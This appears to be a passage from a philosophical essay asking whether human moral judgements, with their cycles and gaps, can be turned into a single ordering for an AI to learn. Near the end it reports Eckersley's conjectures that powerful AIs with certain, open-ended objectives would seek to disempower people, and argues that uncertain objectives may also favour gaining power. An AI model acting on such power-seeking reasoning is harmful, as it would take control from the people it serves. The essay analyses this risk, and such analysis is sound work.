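Regenwetter and colleagues argue that majority choices can mislead. They imagine an academic who always meets her student at the nearest of three places: the alumni centre (A), the business library (B) or the coffee shop (C). She teaches in a different building on each of three days:

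| Day | Places from nearest to furthest |
|---|---|
| Monday | A, B, C |
| Wednesday | B, C, A |
| Friday | C, A, B |

Over the term, she chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A, each two thirds of the time. Her majority choices form a cycle even though every choice follows a transitive ranking.

Regenwetter and colleagues therefore test whether a mixture of transitive rankings could have produced someone's choices. Whenever a ranking puts x above y and y above z, it also puts x above z. If P(x, y) is the share of the time that someone chooses x over y, it follows that

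P(x, y) + P(y, z) − P(x, z) ≤ 1.

The academic's choices satisfy this condition, because ⅔ + ⅔ − ⅓ = 1. Someone who chose A over B 90 per cent of the time, B over C 90 per cent and A over C 70 per cent would fail it, since the total is 1.1. But that person would pass Tversky's test, because all the majority choices agree with the ranking A, B, C.

The researchers applied their test to 107 datasets in which many people chose between pairs of options. Only four datasets deviated significantly from a mixture of transitive rankings, about as many as expected by chance. The researchers also cite Geoffrey Iverson and Jean-Claude Falmagne's earlier reanalysis of Tversky's experiment. With the correct statistical test, only one student's choices significantly violated even Tversky's own condition.

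Later work has not settled the matter. *Risky decision making: Testing for violations of transitivity* notes that several attempts to replicate Tversky's pattern failed. But in *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor fitted a model to six replications of the lottery task. In their model, people compare lotteries one feature at a time, which can produce either transitive or intransitive preferences. The model fitted most people's choices very well, and many people violated Tversky's condition in ways it predicted.

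Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, criticises the mixture test for assuming that people draw at random from a mixture of preferences each time they choose. The test also uses only overall frequencies, which can hide a cycle. Suppose a person ranks x over y, y over z and z over x on half of all days, and has the reverse cycle on the other half. They choose each option half the time in every pair, so they pass the test although their preferences are cyclical every day. To look for such cycles, researchers can repeat the questions within a session, when disagreements are more likely to be slips, and check whether the same cycle keeps appearing.

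These experiments mostly concern small sums of money, so we can't infer from them how common moral cycles are. But suppose someone's moral priorities vary from day to day as the academic's location does. Their ordering is transitive every day, yet no utility function is compatible with what they judge on most days. So showing that people are always transitive would not be enough to give an AI a single ordering to follow.

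### Differences too small to notice

The coffee cups with one extra grain of sugar each are an example of a semiorder, an idea that the psychologist Duncan Luce introduced in 1956. In a semiorder, every option has a utility, but people notice a difference only if it is larger than some threshold. If the threshold is 1, then

x ≻ y exactly when u(x) > u(y) + 1.

If three options have utilities of 0, 0.6 and 1.2, a person notices only the difference between the first and the third. As with the coffee, "no noticeable difference" is not transitive.

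Strict preference is still transitive, because if x is more than 1 above y and y is more than 1 above z, then x is more than 2 above z. A semiorder of this kind has no cycles, and u is a compatible utility function.

Limited perception can't explain every gap in a moral ordering. In the six-world example, the two flourishing worlds, F and C, may be unranked against each other because their utilities are too close to distinguish. But this can't explain why the strange world, N, is unranked against both F and lasting subjugation. The person ranks F above today's world and today's world above subjugation, so F must be more than two thresholds above subjugation. N therefore can't be within one threshold of both.

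Thresholds can cause real cycles when people apply them to one consideration at a time. Suppose a person compares three policies by the number of lives they save, ignores differences of less than 10, and uses fairness to decide the close cases:

| Policy | Lives saved | Fairness |
|---|---|---|
| X | 100 | High |
| Y | 108 | Medium |
| Z | 116 | Low |

The person prefers X to Y and Y to Z because the first option in each pair is fairer and the difference in lives saved is small. But they prefer Z to X because Z saves 16 more lives. Tversky designed the gambles to encourage this way of choosing. Unlike a random mistake, this way of choosing would produce the same cycle every time, so asking the person again would not remove it.

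### The same question on different days

In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences*, Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues (2024) asked people which of two patients should receive a kidney. Participants answered 60 questions in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six questions appeared in every session, with the patients and their details reordered to make the repeats harder to recognise. The researchers analysed the answers of 19 people in a first study and 52 in a second.

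In one hard question in the second study, participants chose between a patient who would gain 10 years of life and one who would gain 20. The first was underweight, had an elderly dependant and had been waiting longer. The second was obese and would be able to work more hours. Participants as a group chose the first patient 53 per cent of the time.

The researchers measured stability as how often a person gave their more common answer to a repeated question. Average stability was at least 99 per cent on the easy questions in both studies, but between 86 and 88 per cent on the three hard questions in the second study. Only five of the 52 people were perfectly stable on all six repeated questions.

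A stability of 86 per cent is less impressive when compared with chance. Someone who tossed a coin 20 times would score about 59 per cent on this measure, because one side usually comes up more often than the other. The average and spread of scores on the hard question above imply that a person who answered it twice would contradict themselves about one time in five.

Carelessness doesn't seem to be the main cause. On the hard questions, people took longer when they departed from their usual choice. The researchers also estimated how much weight each person gave to each detail and scored the patients accordingly. People's answers were less stable when the two patients' scores were close, as one would expect if they found the decision difficult or were nearly indifferent.

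The researchers then trained a separate statistical model on each person's answers in each session and compared the models' predictions for every possible pair of patients. Two models of the same person, trained on sessions from different days, agreed about 80 per cent of the time, only slightly more than the roughly 74 per cent for models of different people. Part of the disagreement comes from having only 60 answers per session, since models trained on simulated people who followed a fixed rule agreed only 88 per cent of the time.

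Boerstler and colleagues mention similar results for dilemmas about sacrificing some people to save others. In a 2023 study by Paul Rehren and Walter Sinnott-Armstrong, between 8 and 20 per cent of participants changed their minds about whether the sacrifice was right.

The kidney studies were small, mostly American and about one type of decision. Still, their results fit a partial ordering better than a complete one. People stuck to the judgements that almost everyone shared and wavered on those that divided the group. An ordering that included only the stable judgements would have few contradictions, but it would not rank many of the difficult cases where people might want an AI's help.

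### When people would rather not decide

Most of these experiments make people choose, so a person with no view still has to give an answer. For the same reason, GARP can't reveal gaps in a person's ordering. It tests whether a complete ordering could explain the person's choices, which doesn't show that they have one.

In *Indecision Modeling* (2020), McElfresh, Chan and colleagues tested what happens when people can decline to choose. They asked 15 questions about which of two patients should get a kidney. One group of 60 people had to pick a patient, while another group of 62 could also choose to toss a coin.

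| Group | Votes for the more popular patient | Votes for the other patient | Coin tosses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had to choose | 751 | 149 | Not available |
| Could toss a coin | 581 | 74 | 275 |

The second group tossed a coin 30 per cent of the time. If people who tossed a coin would have chosen at random when forced to decide, we could count each toss as half a vote for each patient. The more popular patient would then have 77 per cent of the vote, compared with 83 per cent in the group that had to choose. If we ignore the coin tosses instead, the figure is 89 per cent. Both figures are significantly different, statistically, from 83 per cent, so neither method reproduces the answers people give when they have to choose.

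McElfresh and colleagues give an example with two patients who are identical except that one has three alcoholic drinks a week and the other has four. When forced to choose, people overwhelmingly pick the one who drinks less, but most would toss a coin if they could. Forcing a choice therefore suggests a strong preference for the lighter drinker, even though most people would rather give both patients an equal chance.

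The researchers ran a second experiment to study why people toss coins. They gave 132 people the option of tossing a coin and another 132 no such option, and each person answered 40 questions. They then fitted several models to the answers of the 106 people who used the coin at least once. In one model, a semiorder with random noise, people toss a coin when the difference between the patients is below a threshold. This was the best model for 29 people. For another 22, the best model was one in which people toss a coin when both patients seem deserving. A neural network was best for another 30, but it doesn't explain why people are undecided.

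The researchers also tried a model in which people choose only if one patient is better in every respect by some margin, and otherwise toss a coin. It resembles the simplest kind of partial ordering, but it was not the best model for anyone in this group. With only 20 answers per person for fitting, the experiment can't rule out more complicated partial orderings. A person may also toss a coin because they find the patients equally deserving, can't compare them, think a lottery is fair, or don't want responsibility for the decision.

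*Internal Pluralism and the Limits of Pairwise Comparisons* (2026) distinguishes indifference, where either answer is acceptable, from conflict, where strong considerations pull in opposite directions. In one interview it cites, someone had to choose between a patient who would live 10 more years and had one dependant, and a patient who would live 20 more years and had none. The paper classifies the response as conflict. Forcing people to choose can hide this distinction and make it harder to learn their values accurately.

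Replacing human participants with language models may also hide indecision. In *Who Gets the Kidney?* (2025), people used a coin-toss option across a range of questions about who should get a kidney, while language models rarely did, however the researchers worded the option. A developer who relied on a model's answers would therefore record many definite rankings where people would have been undecided.

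## Do moral principles lead to cycles or to gaps?

Most people in the token and war experiments were consistent, but each experiment involved only one trade-off. Philosophers have found small sets of moral principles that produce a cycle when combined, even though each principle seems hard to deny. No utility function is compatible with the judgements of someone who accepts all the principles in such a set. Leaving some pairs of outcomes unranked removes the cycle. But a single gap isn't enough to give a partial ordering, so other pairs have to be left unranked too.

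### The mere addition paradox

The philosopher Derek Parfit published the best-known of these puzzles in 1984. Huemer's *In Defence of Repugnance* (2008) gives a simple version with three possible worlds. Each person's welfare is positive if their life is worth living and negative if it is worse than not existing.

| World | People | Total welfare | Average welfare |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 million at 100 | 100 million | 100 |
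| A+ | 1 million at 101 and 99 million at 1 | 200 million | 2 |
| Z | 100 million at 3 | 300 million | 3 |

The worlds are alike in every other respect, such as freedom and justice. Many people would make these judgements:

1. A+ ≻ A. Everyone in A is slightly better off in A+, which also contains 99 million extra people whose lives are worth living.
2. Z ≻ A+. The same number of people have more welfare in total and on average, and they share it equally.
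3. A ≻ Z. A million wonderful lives seem better than 100 million lives that are barely worth living.

Together they form the cycle Z ≻ A+ ≻ A ≻ Z. Huemer points out that someone with such preferences would pay a little to swap A for A+, then A+ for Z, and then Z for A, ending up with A again but less money.

Parfit's "Repugnant Conclusion" is the view that, for any population of very happy people, a large enough population with lives barely worth living would be better. Huemer accepts this conclusion and rejects the third judgement. He suspects that people who compare A with Z imagine which world they would rather live in, and so ignore how many others get to live at all. People also have trouble imagining large numbers, so a hundred million lives may not feel very different from a million. The first judgement has better support, because everyone who would exist in either world has a selfish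 reason to prefer A+. If Huemer is right, the world with more total welfare is always better in cases like these, and the ordering has neither cycles nor gaps.

He concedes that most philosophers disagree. His argument is also about which judgements are true, whereas Dearnaley wants to describe the intuitions people share. If nearly everyone has an evolved intuition that A is better than Z, that judgement belongs in Dearnaley's ordering even if it comes from a failure of imagination.

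### Impossibility theorems

The philosopher Gustaf Arrhenius has proved several theorems of this kind from more general principles. Eckersley (2019), in *Impossibility and Uncertainty Theorems in AI Value Alignment*, reports the simplest one, which has four principles:

1. Quality: some perfectly equal population with very high welfare is at least as good as any population with very low positive welfare, however large.
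2. Dominance addition: making everyone better off and adding people with lives worth living doesn't make a population worse.
3. Inequality aversion: if a well-off group lives alongside enough badly off people, it would be at least as good for everyone to live at a given level in between.
4. Egalitarian dominance: if two populations are the same size, and everyone in the first has the same welfare, which is higher than anyone's in the second, then the first is better.

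The conflict appears when we add a world Y, in which 100 million people all have a welfare of 2. Suppose A is good enough for the quality principle to apply, and 99 million badly off people are enough for inequality aversion to apply. Then A+ is not worse than A, Y is at least as good as A+, and Z is better than Y. If the ordering is complete, "not worse" means "at least as good", so Z must be better than A. But the quality principle implies the opposite. Someone who thinks 99 million is too few can use a larger number, because the quality principle applies to populations of any size.

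Anyone who accepts the Repugnant Conclusion will reject the quality principle. Arrhenius (2011), in *The Impossibility of a Satisfactory Population Ethics*, therefore proves a theorem that doesn't rely on it. No ordering of populations satisfies egalitarian dominance and all of the following:

- For some number of people, giving them all excellent lives instead of barely worthwhile ones is at least as good as making one other person slightly better off.
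- A slight loss to one person is acceptable if it brings enough worse-off people up to that person's new level.
- There is some group of suffering people such that adding any number of people with lives worth living is at least as good as adding that group.
- Adding some number of people with excellent lives is at least as good as adding some number of people with terrible lives along with any number of people whose lives are barely worth living.

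The last principle is easier to accept than the quality principle. Someone might prefer a vast population with barely worthwhile lives to a small happy one, but change their mind if the vast population also included people in agony.

Arrhenius's proof doesn't assume that the ordering is complete. Most of these principles require one population to be at least as good as another, so leaving those populations unranked would violate them. The proof does assume that a finite number of slight steps can connect any two welfare levels. Without this assumption, an ordering can satisfy all the principles by giving higher kinds of welfare absolute priority over lower ones. But such an ordering, like the one that puts freedom before any amount of wealth, may have no utility function.

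### Spectrum arguments

The philosophers Stuart Rachels and Larry Temkin found apparent cycles that involve only one person's life. Nebel (2018), in *The Good, the Bad, and the Transitivity of Better Than*, describes one with 26 outcomes. Outcome 1 is a year of excruciating agony. Each later outcome lasts twice as long as the one before, with slightly less intense pain. Outcome 26 is about 34 million years of discomfort no worse than a hangnail.

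Each outcome seems better than the next, since a slight reduction in pain hardly makes up for enduring it for twice as long. Yet many people think outcome 26 is better than outcome 1. Rachels and Temkin conclude that "better than" isn't transitive.

Philosophers such as John Broome reply that "better than" is transitive because of what "better" means. Dorr, Nebel and Zuehl (2023), in *The case for comparability*, illustrate this with an invented word. If John is glofer than Mary and Mary is glofer than Fred, we know that John is glofer than Fred, even without knowing what "glof" means. Transitivity seems to be part of the grammar of comparison, so it should hold for "better" too.

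Temkin answers that "better than" can also stand for a relation that matters morally and need not be transitive. He suggests that, in this sense, an outcome is better than another if we have most reason to prefer it. Nebel therefore gives an argument that doesn't assume transitivity. Suppose we add three years of ecstasy to every outcome, and this is just enough to make outcome 1 neutral overall. Outcome 4, with eight years of nearly the same pain, is surely still bad. Anything worse than something bad is also bad, so outcome 5 and every later outcome, including outcome 26, are bad. But outcome 1 seems worse than outcome 26, so it must be bad too, which contradicts the assumption that it is neutral.

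Huemer also argues for transitivity by supposing that four unrelated things form a cycle, w ≻ x ≻ y ≻ z ≻ w. Having w and y should be better than having x and z, because w is better than x and y is better than z. But having x and z should also be better than having w and y, because x is better than y and z is better than w. Each pair would then be better than the other.

These arguments give good reason to think that the 26 judgements can't all be true. They don't show which one is false, or that people don't make all 26. Nebel suspects that the puzzle is like the one about the heap of sand that seems to remain a heap whenever we remove a grain. A slight difference in intensity never seems to matter as much as doubling the duration, but 25 slight differences add up to the difference between torture and a hangnail. If so, an AI that learned these comparisons one pair at a time would learn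 a cycle, and it couldn't tell from the data where the mistake was.

Some spectrum arguments fail for the simpler reason that a quantity can keep falling without ever reaching a given level, as Broome (2025) points out in *The Continuum Fallacy in Moral Philosophy*. Parfit, for example, described a series of populations, each larger and slightly less happy than the one before, but better, and concluded that the series must eventually reach lives barely worth living.

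For example, suppose the value of n million people with welfare w is w × n/(n + 1). A, with one million people at 100, has a value of 50. Three million people at 70 are better, with a value of 52.5, and 19 million at 60 are better still, with a value of 57. We can always find a better population with slightly lower welfare. But any number of people with a welfare of 3 have a value below 3, so no such population is better than A. This ordering of populations in which everyone has the same welfare is complete and transitive, and it avoids the Repugnant Conclusion.

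Broome's point removes one reason to believe in gaps, since Parfit thought that only imprecise comparisons could stop the series. It doesn't apply to Nebel's 26 outcomes, because that series reaches mild pain in a fixed number of steps. It also doesn't apply to the mere addition paradox, which needs only three worlds, one of them unequal.

### Small improvements and four kinds of gap

Some moral choices suggest that the ordering has gaps even when no cycle threatens. Suppose a city can turn an empty building into a hospice for 20 dying people or a school for 200 refugee children. Now suppose the hospice could take 21 people. This makes it a better hospice, but probably doesn't settle the choice. Dorr and colleagues set out the argument from small improvements in a general form, which here has three premises:

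1. Neither the hospice nor the school is better than the other.
2. The larger hospice is better than the original one.
3. The larger hospice is not better than the school.

As with the lawyer and the clarinettist, it follows that the hospice and the school are not equally good, so neither is better than, worse than, or exactly as good as the other.

A compatible utility function would have to rank the school below the larger hospice or above the original one, although the person does neither.

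The possible explanations are the same as for the two careers, but they differ about whether the premises are true:

| Explanation | How the hospice and school compare | Are the premises true? |
|---|---|---|
| Incomparability (Raz) | Neither is better, and they aren't equally good | Yes |
| Parity (Chang) | They are "on a par", a fourth way of comparing | Yes |
| Vagueness (Broome) | One ordinary relation holds, but it is indeterminate which | The first and third can't both be true, but it is indeterminate which is false |
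| Ignorance | One ordinary relation holds, but nobody knows which | The first or third is false |

*Parity, Imprecise Comparability, and the Repugnant Conclusion* by Chang describes a standard view on which every ranking uses "better", "worse" or "equally good", and if things have more than a bare order, a scale of units can measure the differences between them. Parity is an alternative to this view. Two things on a par can be compared, so a person who judges them to be on a par has an opinion about them. But the compatibility condition applies only when one outcome is better, so it doesn't distinguish parity from incomparability.

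Broome argues that a comparison can't be both vague and incomparable. He relies on the principle that if y is not better than x, and it isn't definitely false that x is better than y, then x is better than y. The same principle should hold for other comparisons, such as "heavier". Dorr and colleagues respond with an example in which someone solders a bronze crown onto a statue. Partway through, it is indeterminate whether the crown is part of the statue. The original bronze certainly isn't heavier than the statue, and it isn't definitely false that the statue is heavier, so Broome's principle implies that the statue is heavier. By the same reasoning, the original bronze and the crown together are heavier than the statue. This would mean that only some of the crown is part of the statue, which is certainly false.

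Even so, Dorr and colleagues agree with Broome that there are no incomparable pairs. If someone tells us that Taylor's paper isn't as good as Kyle's, we conclude that Kyle's is better. This inference seems valid for every comparative word, but it would fail if two papers could be incomparable. Dorr and colleagues must therefore reject the first or third premise about the hospice.

Under all four explanations, people who can't choose between the hospice and the school have a gap in their judgements, so an ordering made from those judgements has a gap too. Whether anyone should fill it depends on which explanation is right. If the cause is ignorance, there is a correct answer to look for, but if the two options really are incomparable or on a par, an AI that ranks one above the other is making a mistake.

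### How gaps break a cycle

Parfit's original version of the mere addition paradox leaves room for a gap in the ranking. A handout from Pomona College (2021) gives an example. A has 100 people with a welfare of 1. A+ has the same 100 people, no better off, and another 100 people with a welfare of 0.4. B has 200 people with a welfare of 0.8. B is better than A+ in total welfare, average welfare and equality. But because the original people gain nothing in A+, someone might say only that A+ is not worse than A. If A+ and A are unranked, it doesn't follow that B is better than A. Huemer made the original people slightly happier in A+ to block this response.

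Leaving A and A+ unranked doesn't allow someone to keep the judgement that A is better than B, because if A ≻ B and B ≻ A+, transitivity implies A ≻ A+. Nebel observes that some people may still want to judge that A ≻ B and B ≻ A+ while leaving A and A+ unranked. These judgements are not transitive, but they contain no cycle, so nobody could take money from such a person through a cycle of trades.

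Some utility functions are compatible with these judgements, such as one that assigns 3 to A, 2 to B and 1 to A+. But an AI with this function would use resources to prevent the extra people in A+ from existing, even though the person denies that adding them makes things worse. The compatibility condition allows this because it doesn't require the function to respect judgements that one outcome is not worse than another.

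Someone who wants a partial ordering must leave A unranked against both A+ and B. Eckersley proves more generally that if principles require a cycle of comparisons, a partial ordering must leave at least two of them open. If only one were left open, transitivity would determine it from the others. Eckersley calls a principle "uncertainly satisfied" when the pair it applies to is unranked rather than ranked the wrong way.

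Two gaps also create others. In the theorem with four principles, suppose A is unranked against A+ and Z. Then A must also be unranked against Y, in which everyone has a welfare of 2. If A were better than Y, it would also be better than A+. If Y were better than A, Z would also be better than A. In general, two gaps split a cycle into two chains, and every outcome in one chain is unranked against every outcome in the other.

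Among the 26 outcomes with pain, at least 25 pairs must therefore be unranked, and possibly as many as 169. Suppose someone keeps the judgement that 34 million years of mild discomfort are better than a year of agony, but doesn't rank outcome 10 against 11 or outcome 15 against 16. Outcomes 11 to 15 are then unranked against all 21 others. Outcome 16 must also be better than outcome 10, although each outcome is supposed to seem better than the next. A wider band of unranked outcomes makes this reversal less abrupt, but adds gaps. *Can Parfit’s Appeal to Incommensurabilities Block the Continuum Argument* reaches a similar conclusion about Parfit's series of populations. It finds that gaps can stop the series only if they are "very thoroughgoing", which is highly atypical of incomparable things, though parity might explain it.

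Nebel has two further objections to gaps in a spectrum. The first is that neighbouring outcomes are very similar, whereas the most convincing examples of incomparable things are very different from each other. Parity avoids this objection but not the second. Nebel describes a series that changes gradually from long mild pleasure with a year of agony, which seems bad overall, to three years of ecstasy with long mild pain, which seems good. Suppose some neighbours are on a par. If the first of them is bad, the second must be bad too, because an outcome that wasn't bad would be better than one that was. Repeating this step along the series implies that the last outcome is also bad, even though it seems good.

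### Eckersley's case against a complete objective

Eckersley concludes from the impossibility theorems that an AI making high-stakes decisions about human lives should not have a complete ordering of outcomes. Besides imagined superintelligent machines, this applies to autonomous weapons, tools that assess the risk posed by criminal defendants, and systems that allocate doctors' time, all of which make trade-offs between lives. Some organisations already use a single measure for these decisions, such as quality-adjusted life years, and the theorems apply to those measures too.

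Eckersley considers several ways to avoid this conclusion:

- An AI might make only small decisions. But bureaucracies already face the same conflicts on a small scale, and a chain of small decisions can have large effects.
- It might learn its objective from people instead of following a formula. But if the learned objective ranks everything, it must still violate one of the principles, and the people who train it will show the same conflict in their choices between pairs.
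- Its designers might set an exchange rate between total and average welfare. But a rate that seems sensible for today's population could make average welfare irrelevant if the population grew much larger.
- They might simply accept one of the unwelcome conclusions, as Huemer does. Eckersley thinks this would be irresponsible while there is so little agreement about which one to accept.

The argument about learning applies to Dearnaley's proposal. Even if the human ordering leaves A unranked against A+, Y and Z, an AI with a compatible utility function must rank A against them. Its ranking contradicts none of the comparisons that people kept, but it violates at least one of the four principles. Dearnaley allows the AI to make this choice, whereas Eckersley wants the AI's own objective to remain incomplete or uncertain.

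One option is a partial ordering, which can leave some pairs of outcomes unranked. Eckersley says that people who can't choose between two options may be torn between aims that can't be traded off against each other, rather than ignorant or indifferent. But a partial ordering may not determine what an AI should do. The AI could wait, ask a person, choose at random or look for a clearly better option, though Eckersley admits that none of these is ideal.

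The other way is to assign probabilities to complete orderings. For example, an AI might be 70 per cent sure that one outcome is better than another. Eckersley proves that when n principles form a cycle, the AI must assign a probability of at least 1/n to violating one of them. Every complete ordering violates at least one principle in the cycle, so the probabilities of violating each principle add up to at least 1 and can't all be below 1/n.

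With four principles, the minimum is 25 per cent. An AI reaches it by giving equal probability to these rankings:

| Ranking, from best to worst | Principle it violates |
|---|---|
| Z, Y, A+, A | Quality |
| Y, A+, A, Z | Egalitarian dominance |
| A+, A, Z, Y | Inequality aversion |
| A, Z, Y, A+ | Dominance addition |

It would be strange to have this much doubt about egalitarian dominance, which requires only that it is better for everyone to have a welfare of 3 than for everyone to have 2. An AI that is certain of this principle must assign a probability of at least one third to violating one of the other three.

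Probabilities make it easier to act. Eckersley suggests that an AI could choose the option most likely to be best if its probability is far enough above the next option's, and otherwise ask for supervision. But comparing options two at a time can recreate the cycle. Under the four rankings above, there is a 75 per cent probability that Z is better than Y, and the same probability that Y is better than A+, A+ than A, and A than Z. An AI that always chose the option more likely to be better would therefore cycle, as the academic's majority choices among three meeting places do.

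Eckersley ends with two conjectures but proves neither. The first is that powerful AIs with certain, open-ended objectives will almost always try to disempower people and other agents, who might get in their way. The second is that AIs with uncertain objectives will do this only if those agents are likely to threaten a wide range of objectives. Eckersley compares the first case to totalitarian movements, which have often been certain of their own morality. The second conjecture is doubtful because power is useful for many objectives, so an AI that doesn't know which objective is right may want power to keep its options open.

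### Moral indefinability

Even a better theory may not remove all these conflicts. Moral indefinability is the view that no ethical theory gives acceptable answers to every moral dilemma while also being as simple, precise and free of arbitrary rules as we would like. A theory might have to leave some important questions unanswered, or switch from one principle to another when enough lives are at stake, with no good reason for the threshold.

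The main argument for this view is that evolution gave people responses to the kinds of situation their ancestors faced, rather than a general procedure for making moral decisions. Different pressures produced different responses, which sometimes conflict. Modern dilemmas can involve far more people and much more extreme trade-offs than those situations did. For example, most people think that killing children is terrible but choosing not to have any is fine. The second judgement is hard to extend to the whole species, because many people also think that human extinction would be terrible even if it happened only because everyone stopped having children.

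Moral concepts also have unclear boundaries. Nobody can say exactly when a table becomes a desk, or whether a virus is alive, and the boundaries of contentment or boredom may be just as unclear. If moral intuitions depend on such concepts, making those intuitions precise will involve arbitrary choices.

This is close to Dearnaley's explanation of why evolved intuitions don't cover unfamiliar subjects, but it predicts cycles as well as gaps. People have no response to the strange world, N, but they have conflicting responses to a world with a hundred million barely happy people.

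Idealised reflection, of the kind that coherent extrapolated volition relies on, might not resolve the conflicts, because different ways of idealising a person could lead to very different moral views. An idealised person might also conclude that some moral questions have no precise answer.

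## Can context and duty be written into outcomes?

Some judgements that seem inconsistent become consistent once we describe the outcomes more fully, for example by including what else a person could have chosen or who performed an act. Fuller descriptions can turn many moral rules into rankings of outcomes. But without limits on what a description can include, any behaviour would count as consistent. Duties also give different people different rankings, so an AI's designers would have to decide whose ranking it follows.

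### When another option changes the ranking

The economist Amartya Sen gives the example of a dinner guest who can take the last apple from the fruit basket or have nothing. She takes nothing, out of politeness, but would have taken an apple if there had been two. If the only outcomes are "an apple" and "nothing", she ranks "nothing" higher in the first case and "an apple" higher in the second, so no utility function fits both. Leaving the two outcomes unranked would ignore her definite view that taking the last apple is worse.

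Sen (1993), in *Internal Consistency of Choice*, argues that nobody can tell whether choices are consistent without referring to something outside them, such as the person's aims, values or norms. This also applies to tests like the generalized axiom of revealed preference (GARP), which rely on prior assumptions about what counts as the same outcome and what people want more of.

The available options can also carry information. In 1957, Duncan Luce and Howard Raiffa described a diner who orders chicken when the menu has only chicken and steak, but steak when it also has frog's legs. The diner's tastes needn't have changed, since a kitchen that serves frog's legs can probably cook a good steak.

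Sen (1997), in *Maximization and the Act of Choice*, adds that preferences can depend on the process of choosing and on who chooses. A guest at a garden party might be delighted if the host led them to the most comfortable chair, but would not rush to take it themselves. An AI that acts for someone is more like the host than the guest, so what the person would choose for themselves can be a poor guide to what they want the AI to do.

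Adding a third option can also reverse a moral ranking of the first two. The philosopher Joe Horton imagines two children about to be crushed by a collapsing building. Suppose you can either do nothing or save one child and lose both your arms. Saving the child is better, but not required. Now suppose you could also save both children and suffer the same injury. Doing nothing still seems permissible, but saving only one seems wrong, because you could save the other without any further harm to yourself. Many people would therefore rank saving one child above doing nothing in the first case and below it in the second.

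A partial ordering can represent which options are permissible here. It ranks saving both above saving one, and doesn't rank doing nothing against either. It can't also represent the reversal. An AI shouldn't read the reversal as a ranking of results either, because it would then conclude that two children dying is better than one child dying.

### Finer outcomes and their limits

The apple case needs three outcomes instead of two:

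| Outcome | Utility |
|---|---|
| Taking an apple and leaving one for someone else | 2 |
| Taking nothing | 1 |
| Taking the last apple | 0 |

Both of the guest's choices now maximise the same utility function. The rescue case works similarly if "saving one child when you could save only one" and "saving one child when you could have saved both" are different outcomes.

But the same method can fit a utility function to anyone's choices. Suppose a person chooses x over y, y over z, and z over x. We could describe the first choice as "x when the alternative was y" over "y when the alternative was x". Describing the other two the same way gives six outcomes, each of which appears in only one choice. A utility function that assigns 1 to the three chosen outcomes and 0 to the three rejected ones fits perfectly. Dietrich and List (2017), in *What Matters and How it Matters*, object that a ranking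 built like this only restates the original verdicts in a more cumbersome form. An AI also couldn't learn anything from the ranking about a choice it hadn't already seen.

John Broome's *Weighing Goods* (1991) answers this problem by treating two outcomes as different only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. Broome's example is Maurice, who prefers Rome to mountaineering because mountains frighten him, and home to Rome because sightseeing bores him. But he prefers mountaineering to staying at home, because staying at home would be cowardly. These preferences form a cycle unless staying at home to avoid the mountains is a different outcome from staying at home to avoid Rome. Broome's rule allows this distinction only if the cowardice gives Maurice a good reason to prefer one to the other.

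Leaving nothing for the other guests plausibly passes this test, but the order in which a researcher presents two moral dilemmas doesn't, so order effects remain inconsistencies. Dietrich and List let a moral theory use a property that an option has only in relation to its alternatives, such as being the largest slice of cake on offer. But they suggest excluding far-fetched properties that could explain any verdict, such as "being option x in situation K".

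Broome's rule is difficult to use in value learning because an AI needs to know which differences justify a preference before it can define the outcomes, but it is studying people's preferences to find out what matters. Dearnaley, who wants to describe intuitions without justifying them, could instead count any difference that people's shared intuitions respond to. But then the order of the questions would also count if nearly everyone's intuitions respond to it.

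Describing outcomes in finer detail also requires comparing some that nobody could ever choose between. The guest can't choose between taking the last apple and taking one of two, because the basket can't hold only one apple and also hold two. She can still judge which would be better, so the comparison makes sense, but researchers can't check her judgment by watching what she does.

### Duties give people different rankings

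Many people think it is wrong to kill one person even to stop someone else from killing two. Suppose this duty applies to both Ann and Ben, and consider four worlds that are otherwise alike:

- Ann 1: Ann kills one person and Ben kills nobody.
- Ann 2: Ann kills two people and Ben kills nobody.
- Ben 1: Ben kills one person and Ann kills nobody.
- Ben 2: Ben kills two people and Ann kills nobody.

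If one ranking had to guide everyone, it would need to include these judgements:

1. Ben 2 ≻ Ann 1, because Ann may not kill one person to stop Ben from killing two.
2. Ann 2 ≻ Ben 1, because the same is true for Ben.
3. Ann 1 ≻ Ann 2 and Ben 1 ≻ Ben 2, because it is better if the same person kills fewer people.

These form the cycle Ann 1 ≻ Ann 2 ≻ Ben 1 ≻ Ben 2 ≻ Ann 1. No shared ranking can contain them all, even if it leaves other pairs unranked. But there is no problem if each person has their own ranking:

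| Whose ranking | From best to worst |
|---|---|
| Ann's | Ben 1, Ben 2, Ann 1, Ann 2 |
| Ben's | Ann 1, Ann 2, Ben 1, Ben 2 |
| A bystander's | Ann 1 and Ben 1 equally, then Ann 2 and Ben 2 equally |

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Consequentializing* uses promises to explain why the rankings might differ. Abe shouldn't break a promise even to prevent Bert and Carl from breaking theirs. A bystander has no good reason to prefer two broken promises to one, but Abe has a special responsibility for his own promise.

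*Consequentialize This* (Brown 2011) gives a simpler proof. In one world you violate a right and I don't, and in the other I violate a right and you don't. I ought to choose the first and you ought to choose the second, so we can't both be following one ranking. The proof assumes that we could both face this pair of worlds, which Brown admits is unrealistic because the worlds open to me may never be open to you.

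A full enough description of outcomes might avoid the cycle, because the judgements would then be about different worlds. A world in which Ann kills someone to stop Ben, for example, differs from one in which she kills for money. With such descriptions, everyone could share a ranking that puts two killings by Ben above one killing by Ann to stop him. But a bystander would have to use this ranking too, which would give them a reason to stop Ann even though more people would then die.

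Not everyone accepts that duties require separate rankings. Howard argues in *Consequentialism and the Agent's Point of View* that a theory can forbid such acts while treating value as the same for everyone. Dougherty (2011) argues in *Agent-neutral deontology* that a morality of duties need not give people a special concern with their own acts.

### Can every moral theory become a ranking?

Philosophers call turning moral theories into rankings of outcomes "consequentializing". Brown quotes James Dreier's 1993 method, which treats whatever features of an act are relevant under a theory as part of the act's consequences. If a theory forbids breaking promises, a broken promise becomes a bad consequence. Portmore (2007) argues in *Consequentializing moral theories* that this can be done for any plausible theory. Oddie and Milne (1991) had earlier studied how to represent moral theories using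 expected value in *Act and value*.

One reason to write duties into outcomes is practical. Seth Lazar, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry, wants to apply duties to decisions made with incomplete information. Someone who expresses a duty in numbers can weigh a 1 per cent chance of violating it against other considerations, as an AI with a utility function would have to do.

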